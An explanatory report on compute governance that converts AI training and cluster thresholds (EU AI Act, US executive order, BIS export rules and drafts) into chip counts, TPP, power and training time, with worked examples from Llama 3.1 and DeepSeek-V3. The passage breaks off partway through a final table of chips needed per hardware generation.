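# How hardware progress changes the chips and money needed to train frontier AI models, and what that does to cluster thresholds

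## Training runs, chip clusters and what hardware progress changes

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model begins as a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A program feeds it examples, which for chatbots are mostly text, and adjusts the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts a little better. For the largest models, this takes months on tens of thousands of AI chips, which are processors built for AI work. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard for comparing them. A cluster is a set of AI chips connected so that they can work on the same run.

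Since 2023, governments have adopted or considered rules that require, for example, reporting, licensing or monitoring of any cluster above a certain size, called the cluster threshold. These rules assume that anyone who trains a dangerous model needs a cluster above the threshold. That assumption can hold one year and fail a few years later, because chips get faster and cheaper and training methods improve. Testing it requires one equation and careful identification of which terms each kind of progress changes.

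### Why the unit is FLOP

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. The size of a training run is the total FLOP that the chips perform, while the speed of a chip or cluster is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An A100, the Nvidia generation before the H100, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at that speed (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The EU's AI Act sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for a training run, while US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since rescinded, set one of 10²⁰ operations per second for clusters.

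Total training compute is useful to a regulator for two reasons. Developers can estimate it before the run begins, from the size of the model and the amount of data. It also roughly tracks ability, because researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the FLOP spent on a model and how well it predicts. But Heim and Koessler caution that compute correlates only imperfectly with prediction error, as does prediction error with capabilities and capabilities with risk. They call compute a very crude proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter.

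There is some dispute about which phases count as part of a training run. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase on general data, because later tuning usually added about 1% to the total compute. The European Commission requires providers to count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The case for ignoring the later phases has weakened since 2024. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put the post-training share of compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, at about 20%. For sizing a cluster, a difference of that size matters less than the uncertainty about what share of their peak speed the chips reach in practice, which can easily be a factor of two.

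### Why many chips, and why governments look at them

A single A100 running at peak speed would need about a thousand years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers therefore split the work across many chips, which must constantly exchange partial results over links called the interconnect. Each chip holds its share of the model in high-bandwidth memory, which is fast memory in the same package. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) estimates that one training run would take 84 days on 3,072 A100s, each sustaining 163 trillion FLOP/s. A single chip at that speed would take about 700 years.

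A machine of that kind is hard to hide, which is much of its appeal to governments. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that set hardware apart from the other ingredients of AI: outsiders can detect it, its owner can exclude people from using it, anyone with access can count it, and its supply chain runs through a few companies. Data and algorithms have none of them to the same degree, since anyone can copy a published method at almost no cost. A cluster of 20,000 H100s, by contrast, draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and occupies an industrial building that needs permits and a grid connection.

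The same work acknowledges limits to detection. An owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite images do not show which model a data centre's chips are training, or whether they are training one at all. Detection would also become harder if developers learned to spread a run over many sites or over lower-quality hardware. Even so, Erben and colleagues list the monitoring of large clusters among the few ways to find an undeclared run. A regulator who knows which companies own large clusters knows which ones to ask, but this only helps if the run needs a large cluster.

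### The identity

Everything in this subject follows from one identity, which Erben and colleagues use to measure training compute from the hardware side:

**FLOP done = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

A chip's peak speed depends on the number format, meaning how many bits represent each number. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and that speed is one H100-equivalent, the common unit for comparing clusters of different chips. On 8-bit numbers it runs about twice as fast. A FLOP counts as one FLOP in either format, so moving to fewer bits raises the chip speed in the identity and leaves the total unchanged. US export rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length. Multiplying by bit length cancels the speedup from using fewer bits, so the H100 comes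 to 15,840 TPP in both formats.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a run achieves. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory, for messages from other chips and for calculations that have to finish in order. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20% to 60%. Meta's Llama 3.1 achieved 38–43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026). Smaller efforts can do much worse. *EngGPT2* (2026) documents a run on A100s that averaged 21% and fell to about 8% in one stage. The run used 5.7 × 10²² FLOP, which at 21% takes roughly 10,000 chip-days, equivalent to 100 chips running for 100 days. An inspector who assumed 40% for that cluster would have estimated the run at about 1.9 times its reported size.

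The last term is the length of the training run. Erben and colleagues report that recent leading models trained for two to four months, and they think runs longer than a year are unlikely.

Meta published enough detail about its largest Llama 3.1 model to check the whole identity. The model's size and training data imply about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Meta used 16,384 H100s. At 38–43% utilisation, the identity gives a training time of 63 to 71 days, well within the usual range.

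### Three kinds of progress, three different savings

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that must finish in 100 days at 40% utilisation needs about 29,200 H100s. This example assumes that each H100 costs $30,000, a round figure for illustration only, and that only one thing improves at a time.

| Change | FLOP needed | Chips | Cluster's peak speed (FLOP/s) | Cost of chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10²⁶ | 29,200 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | $876 million |
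| Chips twice as fast, at twice the price | 10²⁶ | 14,600 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | $876 million |
| Same chips at half the price | 10²⁶ | 29,200 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | $438 million |
| Better methods halve the FLOP needed | 5 × 10²⁵ | 14,600 | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | $438 million |

Faster chips reduce the number of chips needed for a training run. Better price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar of hardware buys, reduces the cost. The two tend to arrive together, since a new chip's price usually rises by less than its speed, which is probably why people confuse them. Of the three kinds of progress, only better algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a model gains per FLOP of training, reduces the number of operations needed, which in turn reduces both the number of chips and the cost.

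The column for peak speed matters most to anyone drafting a rule. If the cluster threshold is a number of operations per second (FLOP/s), faster or cheaper chips can't bring this run below it, because doing the same work in the same time takes the same total speed, however few chips supply it. Better algorithms can, and so can training for longer. Taking 200 days instead of 100 would halve the speed required, so a threshold in FLOP/s always implies an assumption about the longest plausible run.

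By contrast, a threshold written as a number of chips loosens with every new generation of hardware, because the same number of chips can do more computing. Schemes that rely on seeing the building or its power supply also become less effective. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the leading AI clusters delivered 1.34 times more computing per watt each year. At that rate, a cluster of a given speed needs about a quarter less power each year and becomes easier to overlook, even though its legal status under a FLOP/s rule doesn't change.

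### Cheaper compute: the same model, more people who can train it

Heim and Koessler make a point that legislators have sometimes missed: better price-performance does not change how much compute a given capability requires, so it does not change the risk from a model trained with, say, 10²⁶ FLOP. It does allow more organisations to afford one. They put the cost of chip time for such a run at about $70 million in 2024, with H100s at $1.80 an hour, a rental price they considered rather optimistic. At 40% utilisation, the identity gives $126 million for the same hourly price, so their figure is better read as a floor.

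Heim and Koessler criticise the AI Act on this ground. It directs the Commission to update its thresholds in light of, among other things, "increased hardware efficiency", which they suspect reflects a misunderstanding. Cheaper hardware can be a reason to raise a threshold, because more companies, including smaller ones, would otherwise cross it and need supervision. But a regulator who raises it for that reason accepts more risk to reduce the administrative burden.

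The argument is sound for each model individually but supports fewer conclusions about the total risk. If fifty organisations can train a model that only five could train before, the chance that one of them is careless or malicious goes up, even though no single model has become more dangerous. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make this point themselves in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, arguing that wider access complicates coordination and raises the chance of accidents and misuse.

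Their paper also supplies the standard way to think about who gains from falling costs. An investment of *i* dollars buys a compute budget through hardware price-performance, *f*ₕ, and the budget buys model performance *p* through algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach capabilities that no one had before. A new capability therefore appears first at a large developer, later at companies with moderate budgets, and eventually within reach of individuals, by which time the large developer has more advanced ones.

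The model is deliberately simple. In it, every actor's spending stays constant, all actors get the same improvements, and each uses only models it has trained itself. Relaxing the first two assumptions mostly widens the leaders' advantage, since they have raised their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods secret. Relaxing the third narrows it. When a developer publishes a model's parameters, everyone else gets the capability without a training run, so cluster thresholds don't affect their access. Leaders can also lose their advantage where performance reaches a ceiling, as it did long ago in handwritten digit recognition.

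Cheaper hardware lets new developers afford an existing capability, but they still need as many FLOP as the first developer to train it. To finish in the same time, they need an equally fast cluster, so a FLOP/s threshold that covered the first developer's cluster also covers theirs. Developers who rely on better algorithms need a slower cluster, which may fall below the threshold. The ImageNet figures, like most published cost comparisons, combine both kinds of saving, so they are not enough on their own to determine whether a threshold still works.

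### Why clusters grow at the frontier and shrink behind it

Fixed-capability training runs could fall below a threshold even as frontier runs need ever larger data centres. A frontier run uses as much compute as the leading developers can afford that year. A fixed-capability run aims at a set level of ability, such as that of last year's best model.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found that the speed of the leading systems rose 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and early 2025, as the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year. The largest system had 27,648 chips in January 2019 (Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory) and 200,000 in March 2025 (xAI's Colossus, which cost an estimated $7 billion). Hardware costs rose 1.9-fold a year over the period despite better chips, because developers used the improvements, along with much more money, for larger runs. Erben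 and colleagues note that companies have also tended to use efficiency gains from algorithms to train bigger models rather than to cut spending.

When the target capability is fixed, every gain in hardware or methods reduces the number of chips needed. The cluster in the earlier example had 29,200 chips. Suppose chips become 1.6 times faster over a year and, again purely for illustration, better methods halve the FLOP needed. A developer who wants to train the same model a year later then needs about 9,100 chips and half the original cluster speed. A developer who stays at the frontier and follows the trend reported by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues has 46,700 chips and about two and a half times the original speed. A cluster threshold set just below the original speed still easily covers the second developer but no longer covers the first.

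Some capabilities have never required a large training run. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite AlphaFold, the protein-structure predictor, which took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and warn that specialised biological models of modest size could help someone develop a weapon. A single A100 at peak speed performs 10²⁰ FLOP in under four days.

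## Converting a legal threshold into chips and power

The number 10²⁰ describes both the total operations in AlphaFold's training run and the speed, in operations per second, that Executive Order 14110 sets as its cluster threshold. A cluster exactly at that threshold could in principle do all of AlphaFold's training arithmetic in one second. Anyone converting a threshold into hardware has to settle first whether it is a total or a speed, which chips count towards it, whose use of them matters, and what the rule requires of someone above it. The arithmetic after that is short, and most of the disagreement between conversions comes from the rule's wording.

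### Five thresholds and the duties attached to them

| Instrument | Status | Threshold | What it measures | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Rescinded January 2025 | 10²⁰ operations per second | Machines in one data centre with networking over 100 Gbit/s | Commerce Department to require reports on clusters |
| Commerce proposal (September 2024) | Proposal only | 10²⁰ operations per second, "without sparsity" | Machines with networking over 300 Gbit/s | Quarterly reports |
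| Commerce interim final rule (November 2026) | In force since 19 November 2026 | 12 million aggregate TPP | Computing provided to companies from China and other listed countries | Export licence and customer checks |
| Draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | Draft without legal force | 16 H100-equivalents | Connected AI chips | Monitoring |
| H.R. 9183 | Bill in the US House of Representatives | 50 megawatts | Power of a data centre | Environmental reports |

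Of the five, only the 2024 proposal is a general cluster-reporting rule, one that would apply to the owner of any large cluster, regardless of its purpose or customers.

The executive order directed the Commerce Department to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster report its existence, location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, turned this into a draft regulation in the Federal Register (2024). US companies, citizens and residents, and anyone located in the United States, would have had to notify BIS each quarter of any cluster above the threshold that they had acquired or planned to acquire within six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. Training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations would separately have required notification. BIS estimated that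 between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters at the time. The regulation was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

The two texts use the same speed but different definitions. The order covered machines in a single data centre, while the proposal dropped that condition, so a cluster could extend over several buildings. Both required the machines to be "transitively connected", meaning that a chain of links joins any two of them, even without a direct cable. Neither text makes clear whether the networking figure applies to each link or to a server's total. A server with eight 200 Gbit/s links has 1,600 Gbit/s in total, so it passes the proposal's test only if the total counts.

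The proposal did settle two other questions that the order had left open. Many AI chips run faster on data in which a fixed share of the numbers are zeros, because they can skip the zeros. Manufacturers often advertise this higher speed, which on the H100 is double the ordinary one, but the proposal excludes it with the words "without sparsity". The proposal also counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations. This is the step that makes up most of the work of training, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third.

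### The 2026 rule measures access, not cluster size

The rule now in force is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It responds to a practice in which Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced US chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to rank regularly among the top ten importers of AI chips in those years.

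Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million aggregate TPP to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The provision therefore covers a foreign data centre that rents 800 H100s to a Chinese developer, but not one with 100,000 H100s that serves no such company. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* points out that the text does not cover data centres in the United States at all, because their chips were never exported.

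Capacity at several sites counts together if they are "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites whose networks let them pool their computing and divide up work as if they were one facility, and says a digital link between them is enough. The rule looks at how the sites operate, whereas the order and the 2024 proposal used a networking speed. An operator that starts serving a Chinese customer above the threshold also needs a licence, even if it had no part in importing the chips.

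It is less clear whether the customers count together. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as counting the access that covered companies receive, which suggests that two Chinese tenants with 400 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the threshold as computing supplied to "a" restricted-country company, which would leave both tenants below it. The difference may just be loose drafting by one of the law firms, but an inspector would have to resolve it before calculating a total.

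Suppliers rely heavily on a data centre's customer checks because they can't see who rents its chips. BIS expects the supplier to obtain records of these checks, including whether persons in the listed countries own or control any of the customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide them, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before going ahead, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The licence requirement does not apply to computing used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products in an online shop, if the supplier files a report with BIS.

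BIS has also announced a broad reading of a 2023 control. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau's view that chips need a licence if a company from a listed country is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, using more than 50% of the centre's total computing. This test has no minimum size, so it could cover a site with 100 H100s, which is far below 12 million TPP.

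The rule's opening pages describe its purpose in general terms, as keeping chips out of foreign data centres at "a computing power level that can be used for training or running" advanced models, but they do not derive the 12 million figure from that purpose. The nearest comparison is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. BIS never enforced that rule and has now formally rescinded it. WilmerHale call the 12 million figure notably low.

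The threshold could still change. The rule is an interim final rule, so it takes effect while the agency is still collecting comments, which it will do until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for companies to comment on. Holland & Knight still gave the threshold as 12 million on 1 December 2026. The rule's legal basis could also be challenged. WilmerHale notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its export regulations, and that a bill to give BIS authority over remote access has not become law.

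MIRI's draft, by comparison, is for an international treaty that would set a deliberately low threshold and monitor the chips above it. H.R. 9183 concerns the environment, and a regulator could learn from its reports where large power users are, but not what their chips do. Malaysia may adopt a rule closer to general reporting. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the country's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

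### Deriving TPP

The formula for one chip, which *BIS Buys a New Toaster* gives in words, is:

**TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulates per second (in trillions) × bit length**

For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, the steps are as follows.

1. The chip can perform about 495 trillion multiply-accumulates per second.
2. Each counts as two operations, which makes 990 trillion operations per second.
3. Multiplying by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of 15,840.
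4. The same calculation for 8-bit numbers starts from 1,980 trillion operations per second and again gives 15,840. If the formats give different results, the highest one counts.

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned. A manufacturer's published speed normally includes the doubling in step 2, so an inspector who starts from a data sheet should not double it again. The inspector must also use the speed without sparsity.

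The next table applies the formula to four generations of Nvidia chips. The speeds are peak floating-point rates without sparsity, in trillions of operations per second. GB300 here means one of the 72 AI chips in a GB300 rack. Rubin is the next generation, and its figures are provisional.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | – | – | 4,992 |
| H100 | 990 | 1,980 | – | 15,840 |
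| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 140,000 |

Unlike the H100's, the GB300's TPP depends on the number format. It is 40,000 in 16-bit and 60,000 in 4-bit, because Nvidia added extra circuitry for 4-bit calculations, which run three times as fast as 8-bit ones. A chip's TPP is the highest value across formats, so the GB300's is 60,000.

Small differences in a chip's assumed speed can matter near the threshold. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* puts the B300, the same chip in an ordinary server, at 54,000 TPP, or 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations per second. It uses that figure for the GB300 rack as well and concludes that three racks total about 11.7 million TPP, so a data centre would need four to exceed the threshold. At 60,000 TPP per chip, three racks total 12.96 million and exceed it. Rubin presents a similar but larger problem, because Nvidia quotes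 about 35,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second for training and 50,000 for inference (running finished models). If BIS used the higher figure, Rubin's TPP would be 200,000.

Chips that fall below the export rules' definition of an advanced chip add nothing to aggregate TPP, which WilmerHale defines as the sum over advanced chips and the listed equipment that contains them. Mondaq's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping New Rule Restricting Exports Of AI Chips* (2025) gives the main definition as of January 2025, which required either a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP relative to the chip's area) of at least 5.92. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, is just above the first threshold.

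### The thresholds in chips

Dividing each threshold by the figures for one chip gives the size of a cluster at the line.

| Threshold | A100 | H100 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100-equivalents (253,440 TPP) | 51 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| 12 million TPP | 2,404 | 758 | 200 | 86 |
| 50 megawatts, before cooling | 62,000 | 40,000 | 26,000 | 17,000 |
| 10²⁰ operations per second, in 16-bit | 321,000 | 101,000 | 40,000 | 25,000 |
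| 10²⁰ operations per second, in the chip's fastest format | 321,000 | 50,500 | 6,700 | 2,900 |

The H100 figure for the 2026 rule agrees with other published conversions. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* also gives 758, and The Vanguard USA cites an estimate of about 750 from the news site TechCrunch.

The 16,384 H100s on which Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model come to 260 million TPP, almost 22 times the threshold at which the 2026 rule covers a customer. The same cluster has a 16-bit speed of 1.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, only about a sixth of the threshold in the executive order. Measured at 16 bits, then, the order would have missed a cluster that trained one of the largest models of 2024. In 16-bit terms, the order's threshold is 133 times as high as the 2026 rule's, but the two serve different purposes, so the newer one isn't simply a stricter version of the older.

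Conversions into chips also go out of date. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* notes that the White House described the AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of 26.9 million TPP as "roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs". That is correct for H100s, but the same allowance covers only about 450 GB300s.

### The thresholds in megawatts

The power row is based on 0.8 kilowatts for each A100, 1.25 for an H100, 1.9 for a GB300 and 2.9 for a Rubin chip, including the chip's share of the power used by the server and network. These are rough estimates, and actual consumption depends on the server design and the workload. They also exclude cooling. If cooling and other overheads add 30%, a building supplied with 50 megawatts can power about 31,000 H100s instead of 40,000. Anyone applying a limit in megawatts therefore needs to know whether it refers to the grid connection, peak consumption or the computing equipment alone.

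Under the same assumptions, a cluster of 12 million TPP draws about 0.95 megawatts with H100s, 0.4 with GB300s and 0.25 with Rubin chips. A power-based rule set at 50 megawatts would not detect it. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, BIS guidance from May 2025 pointed exporters towards closer scrutiny of data centres above 10 megawatts. Ten megawatts can power about 8,000 H100s, or 127 million TPP, more than ten times the threshold BIS adopted the following year. With GB300s, the figure is over 300 million TPP.

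A cluster at the executive order's threshold is much larger. At 16-bit precision, it needs about 126 megawatts of H100s or 76 megawatts of GB300s. But if 4-bit operations count, 13 megawatts of GB300s are enough.

### Which operations count towards 10²⁰

Whether a cluster must be reported can depend on the number format used to calculate its speed, and neither the order nor the 2024 proposal specifies one. A company with a cluster of 10,000 GB300s could calculate the cluster's speed in 16-bit numbers, get 2.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per second and conclude that it had nothing to report. An official who used 4-bit numbers would get 1.5 × 10²⁰ and expect a report.

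The official and the company can both cite the text. The proposal refers to the cluster's "theoretical maximum" and gives integer and floating-point operations only as examples of what to count, which favours using the fastest format available. But it also limits the count to operations "for AI training". In 2023 and 2024 that most naturally meant 16-bit numbers, since 8-bit training was still fairly new, and a company could argue that a 4-bit speed is irrelevant if it doesn't train in 4 bits. The official has the better case on a literal reading, because a theoretical maximum depends on what the hardware can do, not on how its owner uses it. That case is stronger when the manufacturer publishes a 4-bit speed for training, as Nvidia does for Rubin.

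The choice of number format changes the result by a factor of two with H100s, six with GB300s, and almost nine with Rubin chips. The ambiguity was tolerable when BIS wrote the proposal, but it would be a serious defect in the same text now.

The order has no rule for sparsity or for how to count multiply-accumulates, so these choices can widen the gap further. A cluster would need only about 25,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ based on the chip's advertised 8-bit speed with sparsity, but 202,000 based on its 16-bit speed with each multiply-accumulate counted as one operation.

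### How each unit changes as chips improve

A legal threshold stays the same while the hardware it covers changes. To compare the limits, the table gives the calculated speed of the largest cluster each one allows, using 16-bit numbers throughout, in units of 10¹⁸ operations per second. It also includes a limit of 1,000 chips for comparison.

| Limit | A100 | H100 | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
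| 1,000 chips | 0.31 | 0.99 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 50 megawatts | 20 | 40 | 66 | 69 |
| 12 million TPP | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 10²⁰ operations per second, in the fastest format | 100 | 50 | 17 | 11 |

A limit on the number of chips loosens fastest, because the same number of chips provides 13 times as much computing performance with Rubin as with the A100. A limit in megawatts loosens more slowly, since newer chips also use more power. At the rate of energy-efficiency improvement that Pilz, Sanders and colleagues found for leading clusters, the computing performance of a 50-megawatt site would double in less than two and a half years.

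The limit in raw operations moves the other way, because a smaller cluster can reach 10²⁰ operations per second as chips gain shorter number formats. The 16-bit speed of a cluster at the limit falls to about a ninth of what it was. A reporting rule in this unit would gradually cover companies its drafters never had in mind, without anyone deciding to extend it. The 2024 proposal predicted that more companies would cross the line over time and relied on the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions.

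A threshold in TPP comes closest to a constant limit, as long as halving the bits only doubles the speed. From the A100 to the H100, 12 million TPP allows exactly the same 16-bit speed. The allowed speed then falls, to less than half by Rubin, because the 4-bit circuits have improved more than the 16-bit ones and now determine the chip's TPP.

But that result depends on measuring in 16-bit numbers. A developer who trains in 4 bits can do more operations under the same TPP limit, and each still counts as one FLOP. Twelve million TPP correspond to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second in 16-bit, 1.5 × 10¹⁸ in 8-bit and 3 × 10¹⁸ in 4-bit. The limit would have loosened fourfold if a 4-bit operation contributed as much to training as a 16-bit one, and not at all if it contributed only a quarter as much. TPP in effect assumes that it contributes a quarter, and how well that assumption holds depends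 on how well developers learn to train with short formats. Even a fourfold change is small compared with the change under a limit on the number of chips, which would allow over 100 times as many operations with Rubin chips in 4-bit as with A100s in 16-bit.

H100-equivalents have the same problem, because the unit can be defined by TPP or by 16-bit speed, and the two definitions no longer give the same result. Two Rubin chips exceed MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents if the unit is defined by TPP, but it takes four if it is defined by 16-bit speed. An agreement that uses the unit has to state which definition applies, preferably with the number written out.

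BIS's 50% test avoids these conversions, since faster chips raise both a customer's computing power and the data centre's total. But a company could rent 40% of a very large data centre, perhaps tens of thousands of H100s, and stay below the 50% threshold, so the test can only supplement a limit on absolute computing power.

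## Estimating the chips and time a training run needs

A threshold equivalent to 758 H100s could be strict or lax, depending on how many chips a dangerous training run needs. Rearranging the identity gives that number:

**chips = FLOP ÷ (peak speed per chip × utilisation × time in seconds)**

The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs take some care. An inspector can work through them in this order.

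1. Estimate the run's FLOP. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token (a word or part of a word), this is 6 × parameters × training tokens. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so only these active parameters count.
2. Choose the number format in which the chips will do most of the multiplication.
3. Take the chip's peak speed in that format, without sparsity. Manufacturers call this the dense speed.
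4. Choose a utilisation that a similar run achieved, measured against the peak speed in the same format.
5. Fix the length of the run.
6. Solve for the number of chips.

The 6 in the first step is the number of operations each parameter needs for each token. Making a prediction takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

Counting a model's total parameters instead of its active ones can wrongly place a training run above a legal compute threshold. *UberWeb* (2026) lists the training compute of several open models, including Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and was trained on 17 trillion tokens. Using the active parameters gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵. Using all 400 billion would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

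The rule also leaves out the operations that relate the tokens of a text to one another, whose share of the total grows with the length of the text. Nvidia's benchmarking guide for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a text of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the rule gives, which is a tolerable error for most purposes.

### Llama 3.1 405B

Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Multiplying those two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches both Meta's total and the figure used in the earlier check of this run. Meta trained in 16-bit precision. When the main phase used all 16,384 H100s, each chip sustained about 400 trillion FLOP/s, which Meta puts at 41% of peak. At that speed, the run would take 67 days on all 16,384 chips, or 26.3 million chip-hours.

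Meta reported 30.8 million chip-hours for this model, equivalent to running 16,384 chips for 78 days, so the estimate is about 15% too low. Part of the gap is downtime, which the estimate misses because the 41% describes only the periods when the cluster was running. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions, mostly from hardware faults, and a single failed chip can force the whole job to restart. Useful training still took up more than 90% of the elapsed time.

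The rest probably comes from operations the rule of six omits, since Meta's measured speed appears to include them. Adding 9% for these operations raises the estimate to 28.7 million chip-hours, and 7% downtime brings it to 30.8 million. The match is closer than the data justify, because Meta ran some stages on fewer chips and others at lower speed, but there is no large unexplained gap.

Dividing the FLOP by all the reported hours is a simpler way to size another run. The result is 342 trillion FLOP/s per chip, or 35% of peak, which already accounts for downtime.

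### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek-V3 is a Chinese mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth of the Llama run's total. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same computing speed in these formats but slower links between chips. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, or 54 days on the whole cluster. Extending the length of text the model can handle and then post-training it brought the total to 2.788 million chip-hours.

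DeepSeek did most of the multiplication in 8-bit numbers, for which the chip's peak speed is 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. Dividing the pre-training FLOP by the reported chip-hours gives 343 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is only 17% of that peak and almost exactly the speed Meta achieved with 16-bit numbers. An inspector who assumed 40% utilisation of the 8-bit peak would have predicted 1.15 million chip-hours of pre-training, less than half the real figure.

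A mixture-of-experts model sends a lot of data between chips. DeepSeek found that this communication initially took about as long as computation, until its engineers arranged for most of the two to happen at once. The run would probably have been even slower in 16-bit, but an inspector still shouldn't apply a utilisation figure from 16-bit training to an 8-bit peak. For this run, assuming 40% of the 16-bit peak would have given 2.3 million chip-hours, a much better estimate.

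### Choosing a utilisation

Two smaller runs extend the comparison. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, used 128 H100s for training and measured 558 trillion FLOP/s per chip. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) reports that Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model ran on 2,048 A100s at 49% utilisation. The identity gives 20 days for this run, and Meta reported about 21.

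| Run | Chips | Main format | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Deep Ignorance* | 128 H100s | 16-bit | 558 | 56% |
| LLaMA 65B | 2,048 A100s | 16-bit | 154 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, while running | 8,192 H100s | 16-bit | 430 | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, while running | 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 400 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, all reported hours | up to 16,384 H100s | 16-bit | 342 | 35% |
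| DeepSeek-V3, all pre-training hours | 2,048 H800s | 8-bit | 343 | 17% |

In these examples, utilisation in 16-bit training falls as the cluster grows. A cluster near a low threshold, such as the 758 H100s of the 2026 export rule, is closer in size to the 128-chip run than to Meta's. If it reaches 56% utilisation instead of the usual 40%, each chip does 1.4 times as much work as a regulator would assume from frontier runs. But a small cluster doesn't guarantee high utilisation, and *EngGPT2* reports an average of 21%.

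### The Llama run on successive chips

A cluster needs a peak speed of 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s to perform 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilisation. The next table shows how many chips that requires. Speeds are dense, in trillions of operations per second. The GB200 is the Nvidia Blackwell version that preceded the GB300.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | Chips | 8-bit speed | Chips | 4-bit speed | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
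| A100 | 312 | 39,000 | – | – | – | – |
| H100 | 989 | 12,400 | 1,979 | 6,200 | – | – |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 4,900 | 5,000 | 2,400 | 10,000 | 1,200 |
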